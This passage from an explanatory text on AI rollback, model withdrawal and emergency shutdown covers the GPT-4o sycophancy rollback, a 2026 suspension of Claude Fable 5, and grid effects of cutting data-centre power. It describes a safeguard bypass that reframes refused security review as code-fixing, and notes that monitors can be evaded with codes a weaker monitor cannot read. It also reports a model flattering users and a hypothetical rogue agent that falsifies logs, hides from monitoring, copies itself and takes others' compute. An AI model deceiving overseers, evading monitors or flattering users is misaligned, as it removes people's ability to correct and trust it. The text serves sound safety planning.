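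While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. The final loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, but the SEC did not estimate how much of it the rollback caused. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so other investors also got better or worse prices than they should have.

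From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had set these emails up as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no second check of the installation and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. That guidance would have been especially useful once trading had begun, because disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, while the rollback could help only if staff had guessed the cause correctly. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

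### Old weaknesses and rollback protection

Even if an earlier version works with today's data, it may have security holes that a later version closed. Attackers sometimes reintroduce these holes by getting the old version installed. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, defines a rollback attack as tricking a computer into installing software older than a version it had already recorded as available. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because the developer's signature on the old version is genuine.

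The established defense is rollback protection. The developer puts increasing version numbers in its signed update records, and the computer rejects any record with a lower number than the last one it accepted. The Update Framework also guards against mix-and-match attacks, in which someone supplies a combination of records that never existed together. A signed snapshot lists the versions that belong together. An AI company that restores last month's model but keeps this month's system prompt and filters creates such a mixture by accident.

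Rollback protection can also hinder the developer's own emergency rollback. If version 8 is faulty, the developer can republish version 7 as version 9, preferably with any security fixes made since then. The developer should also keep a list of versions that no one should reissue because their security flaws are too serious.

With AI models, the weakness that returns may be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests in every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to get dangerous biological information from the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new method.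 If a company rolled back from a system like the second to one like the first, anyone could look up the attack that works on it.

The Institute does not say whether the same developer made both systems, so the difference may partly reflect how much work two companies put into safeguards. Older or smaller models are also not always easier to misuse. In another of the Institute's comparisons, general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into defences, and basic jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems. These results come from two years of testing up to late 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), so the times will be different for current models.

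A company therefore has to test each version it might go back to, using attacks discovered since it retired that version. It can leave its newest filters in place, because many of them are separate programs that monitor conversations. Restoring an old filter in front of a new model is riskier. The Institute warns that an attacker may be able to write in a language or code that a capable model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not.

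### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as an interim measure, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version.

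The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a day's delay affected many conversations, and it made sense to change the prompt first. OpenAI meant the prompt change to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurement of how well this worked. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that a prompt could only partly fix the problem because training had built the flattery into the model's weights.

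OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering. The March version could have been less sycophantic than the April one and still too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

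The rollback thus met a no-regression requirement measured against late March, but late March was a poor baseline. OpenAI could not easily have known how poor, because its release process had no test for sycophancy, and a company that can't measure a fault can't tell which earlier version is free of it. The April update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

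The more lasting remedy was a new model, GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not match these cases to model versions, so nobody can say how many would have been prevented by rolling back to an even earlier version.

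### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI engineers found a fault within minutes but could not reach the controls they needed to reverse it. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company runs its services with Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of machines called clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the work for users, such as running models.

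That afternoon OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on all its clusters. The service made every machine send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, and each query took more work in a larger cluster. With thousands of machines sending them at once, the control planes of most large clusters failed.

The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but OpenAI's programs needed it to look up one another's network addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so programs kept working until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. This delay did more harm than good because the installation continued on the remaining clusters while everything still seemed fine.

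Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers identified the cause by 3:16. They only had to remove the monitoring service, but they needed the control plane to do that, and the service had overwhelmed it. To regain access, they simultaneously made clusters smaller to reduce the number of queries, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface, and added servers to handle the queries already waiting. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, eighty minutes after they found the cause, and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because many programs restarted together and overloaded the systems they were downloading from.

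OpenAI had tested the service the day before, but on a cluster too small to show the problem. It had also checked the service's processor and memory use, but not how many queries it would send to the control plane. Afterwards OpenAI promised to build emergency access that works in any circumstances, and to release bad changes deliberately to test whether its systems could detect them and roll them back. It also planned to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane.

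### A rollback procedure

A company can do most of the work of a rollback before it needs one.

1. Version the model together with everything it depends on. One number should identify a combination of model, system prompt, tools, memory format, filters and settings such as reasoning effort. Engineers can then restore a combination that has worked before, or at least see which parts will differ. They should not restore old copies of users' memory, which would erase everything users have added since.
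2. Test the old version on new data. AWS installs an update on about half of its test servers, then on all of them, then reverses the process. Each stage lasts long enough for every kind of job to run at least once. The test needs several servers, because AWS once missed a fault by testing on a single server, where two versions could never run together. For an AI model, the company should also run its latest safety tests on the old version.
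3. Keep a separate route for issuing the rollback. It needs its own network access, passwords and computing capacity, so that neither an overload nor a misbehaving agent can block it. Engineers should practise using it while the normal route is down.
4. Try the rollback on a small share of traffic. At Knight, removing the new code from one server first could have revealed the mistake before it reached the other six, provided someone was counting the orders from each server.
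5. Choose between going back and repairing forward, which means fixing the current version.

The size of the trial in step four depends on the urgency. If a rollback breaks 1 request in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault. A service that receives 100 requests a second would take 50 minutes to collect them from 1 percent of its traffic, or 5 minutes from 10 percent. After the trial, the company can move the rest of the traffic in large steps. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes replacing a third of the servers at a time. A company can also keep the old version running on a second set of machines and switch traffic back to it, although this is expensive for a large model.

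For step five, suppose the fault does 10 units of harm an hour. A rollback takes 2 hours and causes a one-off loss of 35 units, because staff have to re-enter data that the old version can't read. The old version also has a weakness that does 3 units of harm an hour until a repaired version is ready. If the repair takes t hours, and t is at least 2, the total harm is:

- Going back: 10 × 2 + 35 + 3 × (t − 2) = 49 + 3t
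- Repairing forward: 10t

The two are equal when t is 7, so repairing forward is better if the repair will be ready within 7 hours. Engineers often underestimate how long repairs will take, so they should set a time at which they will go back if the repair isn't finished. If they had prepared the old version to read the new data, the loss of 35 would disappear, and going back would be better for any repair that takes more than 2 hours.

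Sometimes neither is necessary. If the fault is in one new feature that has its own switch, as AWS recommends, engineers can turn that feature off without rolling back anything else. If a fault is doing harm as fast as Knight's did, operators should disconnect the system first and make the comparison while it is off.

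## Withdrawing a model that others depend on

When a developer withdraws a model, its customers need a substitute, whereas a rollback would leave them with some version of the model. Some customers may have built their own products around it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models within hours of a government order, and most customers went without them for 19 days.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

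Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use. Besides the hidden limit on AI research described earlier, it had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with tasks such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

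Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read their paper, on how they did it. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but cooperated when they told it to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to US officials.

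The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

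The company said it had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. At least one customer kept access for longer. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

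Access returned in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public, on Anthropic's own platforms | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had warned of a similar problem, arguing that removing the ability the researchers had used would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

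The government lifted its controls on 30 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had to wait for those services to restore it.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities. The company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government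 standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It later found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading companies.

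If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal did little to prevent use of the technique in the Amazon report, because anyone could have used it on a model that was still available. But the tests covered only what the researchers had demonstrated, and officials could reasonably worry that a similar technique would unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, although it reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were very strong.

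### Known losses and predicted ones

Programs that requested Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed them. Willison's script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail, while new requests "quietly fell back" to Opus 4.8. The two accounts may describe different services, and The State of AI is a small outlet.

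Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, remained available. Some defenders also kept Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed they still had it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned it would no longer get access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that members were at first unsure whether the order covered Mythos Preview, which it did not explicitly mention.

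Security executives predicted much greater harm. The head of the security company Nozomi Networks said the suspension "weakens defenses", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Another executive predicted a "huge logistical problem" for partners in critical industries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Both spoke within days of the order, before anyone could have measured the harm.

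More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that other models had comparable abilities and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. Both claims can be true, but the closer the other models came to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less defenders lost by switching to them.

The episode was also a fairly easy test, because customers had used the new models for only three days and most could go back to what they had used the week before. A hospital that had relied on a model for two years might no longer have the older software or staff who remembered how to work without it. Delaying a release avoids this problem. Perez notes that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, which disrupted no one's existing work.

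### Choosing something narrower than withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes five kinds of measures for a developer that discovers a danger after releasing a model. Most of these kinds appeared in the Fable episode.

| Kind of measure | Example | In June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict users | Block some customers, or admit only those on an approved list | The order barred foreign nationals, and the first stage of the return used an approved list |
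| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests an hour | Not part of the response |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers or switch off a feature | Anthropic trained the new classifier |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Mythos 5 was for defensive security work only |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market or cut its power | Anthropic withdrew both models |

The government ordered a restriction on some users, but Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it could not tell which users the order covered. A developer can use a narrow measure in an emergency only if it has already collected the information and built the controls that the measure needs. Collecting proof of nationality would be costly, since the company would have to ask millions of people for it and keep the records safe.

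O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping an approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. In one of their imagined incidents, the developer rejects such a list because attackers could break into the approved accounts. An approved list helps when the danger comes from malicious customers, but not when the model itself is acting dangerously, because it could do so through any account.

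The framework also recommends that contracts give the developer the right to impose these measures and exempt emergencies from service guarantees. Otherwise, a developer that owes compensation for every hour offline would be under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The measures don't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access. The framework is based on cybersecurity practice and hypothetical cases, not on tests with AI companies.

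Since then, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale might have narrowed the dispute in June. But the companies are drafting a standard for judging their own products, and the four scores leave out the harm that withdrawing a model would do to customers.

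### Safe fallback

Under a proposal known as safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to prepare and test substitutes for models that have important uses, much as hospitals must have backup generators. For example, if a company used a model to watch for intruders on its network and the developer learned that the model might be helping attackers, the developer would move the company to an older model, with instructions rewritten to suit it. Human experts would watch the network more closely until the danger had passed.

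The proposal aims to make withdrawal less disruptive, so that developers who would bear little of the harm are less likely to delay it. It is only a sketch, and it doesn't settle how far back to go. If developers have spent five years releasing models that nobody can fully trust, the last trustworthy one may be too weak to be useful.

The substitute can be something other than an AI model. Suppose a mail-order pharmacy uses a model to check 600 prescriptions a day for dangerous drug combinations.

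| Fallback | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | An older model checks every prescription | It may miss rare combinations |
| Fixed rules | A program compares each prescription with a list of dangerous pairs | It misses anything not on the list |
| Human work | Pharmacists check every prescription | It is slow |
| Pause | The pharmacy sends nothing until the model returns | Patients run out of medicine |

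A pharmacist who can check 12 prescriptions an hour would need 50 hours to check a day's 600, so the pharmacy would need more than six extra pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. Combining the fallbacks is more practical. If 300 are repeats for patients with a week's supply left, they can wait a few days. If fixed rules can safely clear another 200, pharmacists have to check only the remaining 100, which takes a little over eight hours. But the repeats can't wait for 19 days, so the pharmacy would also need a plan for a longer withdrawal.

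Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. These protect best against a fault that many models share, but they are also the most likely to be slow. For dangerous work, a sensible fallback is a weaker model for most of the work and a method without AI for the part that can't wait.

### When 50 units need 20 units of space

A substitute also needs enough capacity. Suppose three AI services share a market:

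| Service | Work carried each hour | Most it can carry | Spare capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Of the market's 30 spare units before the withdrawal, 10 belong to A and disappear if it closes. B and C can take only 20 of A's 50 units, so 30 must be refused or postponed each hour. If B and C try to accept everything, they may overload and fail too.

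Now suppose 10 of the 50 units are urgent (requests from hospitals, for example), 15 need an answer the same day, and 25 can wait. The table shows how many units of each kind go unserved each hour under three rules.

| Rule | Urgent | Same day | Can wait | Work of B's and C's own customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 6 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Most urgent of A's work first | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
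| Most urgent first across all three services | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

The shortage is 30 units in every row. Under the first rule, B and C accept 40 percent of each kind of work on average, so hospitals lose more than half of their service. Under the last rule, nobody loses anything urgent, but some customers of B and C wait because of a fault at a company they never chose. B and C would probably need contract terms that allow this. The companies could not negotiate such terms, or work out which requests come from hospitals, in the hour after a withdrawal.

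Postponed work also adds to the load after A returns. If A is closed for 10 hours, 300 units build up. Once it returns, the three services together have 30 units to spare each hour, so clearing the backlog takes another 10 hours. After a 19-day withdrawal it would take another 19 days, and by then customers would have given up on much of the work.

The shortage is smaller if A withdraws a model but keeps its computers, because it can load an older model on them. If the older model needs no more computing power, A can carry all 50 units itself. This is a strong reason for a developer to keep an older model ready, but that model is less useful to a customer who also needs protection against trouble at the company. On 23 June, during the suspension, several of Anthropic's remaining models began returning errors, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).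 Anthropic had not published a cause, so it is unclear whether the displaced customers contributed to the errors. A customer with a second supplier could have switched if that supplier had spare capacity.

### How a fallback can fail

A substitute model may have the same fault that led to the withdrawal. Anthropic's own tests suggest this was true of Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws as Fable 5. O'Brien and colleagues imagine another incident, in which a model secretly takes computing power from other users. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model without first checking whether that model would do the same. During that check, the developer's customers need a fallback from elsewhere.

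A single order can remove both a model and its substitute. A European company that replaces one American model with another is protected against a technical fault, but not against a US export rule that covers both.

A substitute may also lack an ability that the work requires. Suppose the pharmacy's main model catches 99 of every 100 dangerous combinations and the older one catches 90. The older model would look fine on most days but let through ten times as many dangerous combinations. The pharmacy can find this out beforehand by running past cases through both models. It should include the rare combinations, since the two models will probably agree on the common ones.

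Finally, some planned fallbacks would not work if they were needed. The plan may name a second supplier where the organisation has no account, or whose limit for new customers is a tenth of what the organisation needs. It may assign the work to a nurse who left last year. Sending a small share of ordinary work through the fallback every week would reveal most of these problems. Anthropic had an advantage here because Fable 5 was already passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 when the order came.

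Developers also have to decide whether to switch customers to another model automatically. An automatic switch keeps a service running but, like hidden throttling, can hide a loss of quality, while an error message stops the work. A chatbot that recommends films can switch automatically, but a program that checks drug doses should probably stop and call a pharmacist. Customers know what their programs do, so they should choose in advance.

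### Checklists for developers and customers

A developer whose model other organisations depend on should:

- List the customers whose loss of service could injure someone, with a contact who answers at night, and notify them first. O'Brien and colleagues would notify other businesses next and individual users last.
- Build controls that can cut off one customer, region, use or capability without affecting the rest.
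- Decide which customers may keep access, and in which kinds of emergency nobody may.
- Keep an older model ready to run, and check it for the fault before moving anyone to it.
- Rank work by urgency and agree with other providers on how much they could take.
- Write the right to withdraw the model into contracts, and settle refunds beforehand.
- Publish what has to happen before the model returns, and announce the return in one official place.

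An organisation that depends on the model should:

- List every task that uses it, including tasks done by suppliers' products, and how long each can wait.
- Choose a fallback for each task and name the person who starts it.
- Obtain a guaranteed amount of capacity from a second supplier for urgent work.
- Compare the substitute with the main model on its own past cases.
- Keep a method without AI for any task where a long interruption could injure someone.
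- Find out which staff could lose access under a legal order. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.
- Confirm a reported return with the developer, then test the model again before relying on it.

The last item would have helped in June, when a technology site reported that Fable 5 had returned on 19 June and advised developers on using it. The site retracted the story three days later in Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026). When Fable 5 did return, its new classifier blocked some coding requests that the model had previously answered, so a program that had worked on 11 June could behave differently on 1 July.

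## Cutting power to a data centre

If a developer can't or won't stop a dangerous AI system, the authorities might try to cut power to the data centre where it runs. But engineers design data centres to keep working through a power failure, so disconnecting one from the grid could leave the AI running on backup power. The grid would also have to cope with the sudden loss of a very large customer.

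### Inside the building

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes the usual backup equipment in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply takes over instantly. Most of these supplies use batteries, which last long enough for a generator to start. Others use a flywheel that keeps the electricity flowing until a diesel engine is running. The servers may run without interruption, and they can continue for as long as the generators have fuel.

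To stop the computing, someone therefore has to disconnect the servers from the backup supply as well. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button for this. Like a category 0 stop on a machine, it cuts power immediately, which erases everything in the servers' working memory, including evidence of what an agent was doing.

A sudden cut can also interrupt a server while it is writing to a disk, leaving a file that is partly old and partly new. Most databases first record each intended change in a log, so they can complete or discard it after a restart. Programs without such a log may leave damaged files. A training run also loses the work done since its last checkpoint. A run on 20,000 chips that saves a checkpoint every hour would lose 10,000 chip-hours on average.

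Cooling is a problem mainly when the cut is incomplete, because a densely packed room can overheat within minutes if the cooling fails while the servers continue on batteries. If both lose power together, the servers stop producing heat. NERC warns that cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage disturbances. Operators should therefore switch off the servers first and the cooling last.

### Why the grid speeds up

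Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. When a large customer vanishes, the surplus energy goes into the spinning generators, which turn faster. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second (60 Hz), in step with the generators, so its frequency rises too. The initial rate of increase, in hertz per second, is

ΔP × f₀ ÷ (2 × H × S)

ΔP is the lost load in megawatts, f₀ is the normal frequency, and S is the total capacity of the running generators in megawatts. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply their full output from their stored energy alone, so H × S is the stored energy. The factor of 2 appears because a spinning object's energy depends on the square of its speed, so spinning it 1 percent faster takes about 2 percent more energy.

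If a grid with 30 GW of generators loses 1,500 MW of demand and H is 4 seconds, its frequency initially rises by 0.375 Hz a second. On a grid with 600 GW, the same loss raises the frequency by only about 0.02 Hz a second, a twentieth of that rate.

The formula covers only the first moments. Automatic controls then reduce the generators' output, although generators already running at their minimum cannot go any lower (Power Magazine). If the frequency rises too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which can turn the surplus of power into a shortage. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator considers its system at risk of failure if it loses more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once.

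Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines. The rise is largest near the lost load, so it can cause local problems even when grid-wide frequency barely changes.

### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. Because the fault was still there, the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

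In one incident, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid because the data centres' own controls switched them to backup power. According to NERC's review, the utility had not disconnected any of it. Many of these controls count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, they switch the data centre to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

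The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which normally hold it up. Neither rise endangered the grid, but operators had not expected to lose so much load at once, because they had traditionally planned for the sudden loss of power stations.

Reconnecting the data centres caused no serious problems either. NERC warns that reconnection could cause problems in future, because a large load that returns all at once leaves the grid short of power. It recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

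### The larger event of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the failure of another line in Northern Virginia caused a drop in demand more than twice as large. PJM, which operates the grid there and in a dozen other states, reports that data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power first. This raised the voltage, which caused others drawing 1,099 MW to switch too. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the event did not significantly affect the grid's reliability.

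The second group of data centres matters for emergency planning because a utility that abruptly disconnects one large site could raise the voltage enough for neighbouring sites to disconnect themselves. Planners therefore can't assume that the grid will lose only the load they meant to cut. A loss of 3,800 MW would also have exceeded the Texas limit by almost half.

Like cutting the power, ending a large training run in software can remove a lot of load in seconds, because chips use much less electricity when idle. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that power swings from AI can physically damage grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

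### NERC's alerts and the coming standards

NERC recommended better practices for large loads in September 2025, then found from the replies that the companies running the grid generally lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued a more serious alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "Essential Actions". According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, these include modelling how data centres respond to faults, recording faults in detail and setting up communication between data centres and grid operators.

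The Essential Actions are not mandatory. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions, but face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In July, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warned that load reductions and oscillations were happening within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

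On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. PJM expects rules to follow in 2027 on how severe a voltage dip data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. Under its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), NERC also plans to register large computing sites, which would make them subject to its standards.

These measures address accidental disconnections, but they would also help with deliberate ones. A grid operator with a tested model of a data centre and a direct line to its control room could judge much faster how much load it can safely remove.

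### Could US authorities pull the plug?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It places a power cut last among six measures because cutting power is the least precise and most costly.

| Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
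| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled passwords | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Shutting down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
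| Compulsory network disconnection | Internet and data-centre companies | One connection remains, or the legal power is doubtful |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting power is relevant only if the other measures fail. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the agent might have turned the developer's systems against the developer, or people might not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause several of these failures at once, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

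Colgan and colleagues' main scenario is a moderately dangerous agent running on identifiable hardware. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over this copy. They chose a case of this size because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles.

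They identify five failure modes for a shutdown order, including the difficulty of finding the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Finding the agent is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be in any of many small, inconspicuous sites. Axios adds that powerful systems run across many machines, so there is no single place to cut their power. The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The events in Virginia fit that description.

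The legal problem is mostly speed. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that getting one could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

The US government can already move data centres off the grid quickly to save electricity for other customers. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department allowed a regional grid operator to make data centres use their own generators, and it had issued six similar authorisations for PJM since May, according to Spotlight PA (2026). These orders would not stop a rogue agent, because the computers keep running on generator power.

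Colgan and colleagues also object that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Their scenario supports this objection, since the developer cannot reach the agent and an order to the developer would therefore achieve little.

But a power cut may be useful in fewer cases than the scenario suggests. The white paper acknowledges that it would probably fail against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order. An agent with access to hundreds of organisations might well find another place to run, although it would need a copy of the model and sufficiently powerful hardware. A power cut works best against an agent confined to one place, which is also the easiest kind to stop by other means.

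### Reducing the load in steps

If the data-centre operator is cooperating, it can avoid most of the damage by shutting the site down in this order:

1. Disconnect the network. This stops most harm to the outside world without a sudden loss of load. The operator has to check for secondary connections, such as the separate links that engineers use for maintenance.
2. Save what would disappear. The servers still have power, so there is time to copy their memory.
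3. Shut down the servers in groups, at a pace agreed with the grid operator. A 300 MW site that switches off 10 MW every 30 seconds takes 15 minutes.
4. Prevent the backup supply from taking over. Someone has to disable the generators' automatic start before anyone disconnects the grid, or the generators will do what they were built to do.
5. Disconnect the grid supply once the servers are off and cool.

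In a shared data centre, the operator should limit these steps to the racks the agent is using, if it can identify them, because other customers may include hospitals or emergency services.

Copying all of a server's memory before cutting power may take too long. At 5 gigabytes a second, copying 2 terabytes to disk takes almost seven minutes. The operator should begin with small items that exist only in memory: encryption keys, the list of running programs, open network connections and log entries not yet written to disk. Copying these might take seconds. The agent's working notes come next, then the rest of the memory. Model weights can usually wait, because a copy is already on disk. The operator should store the evidence where the agent cannot alter it.

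### When to cut the power at once

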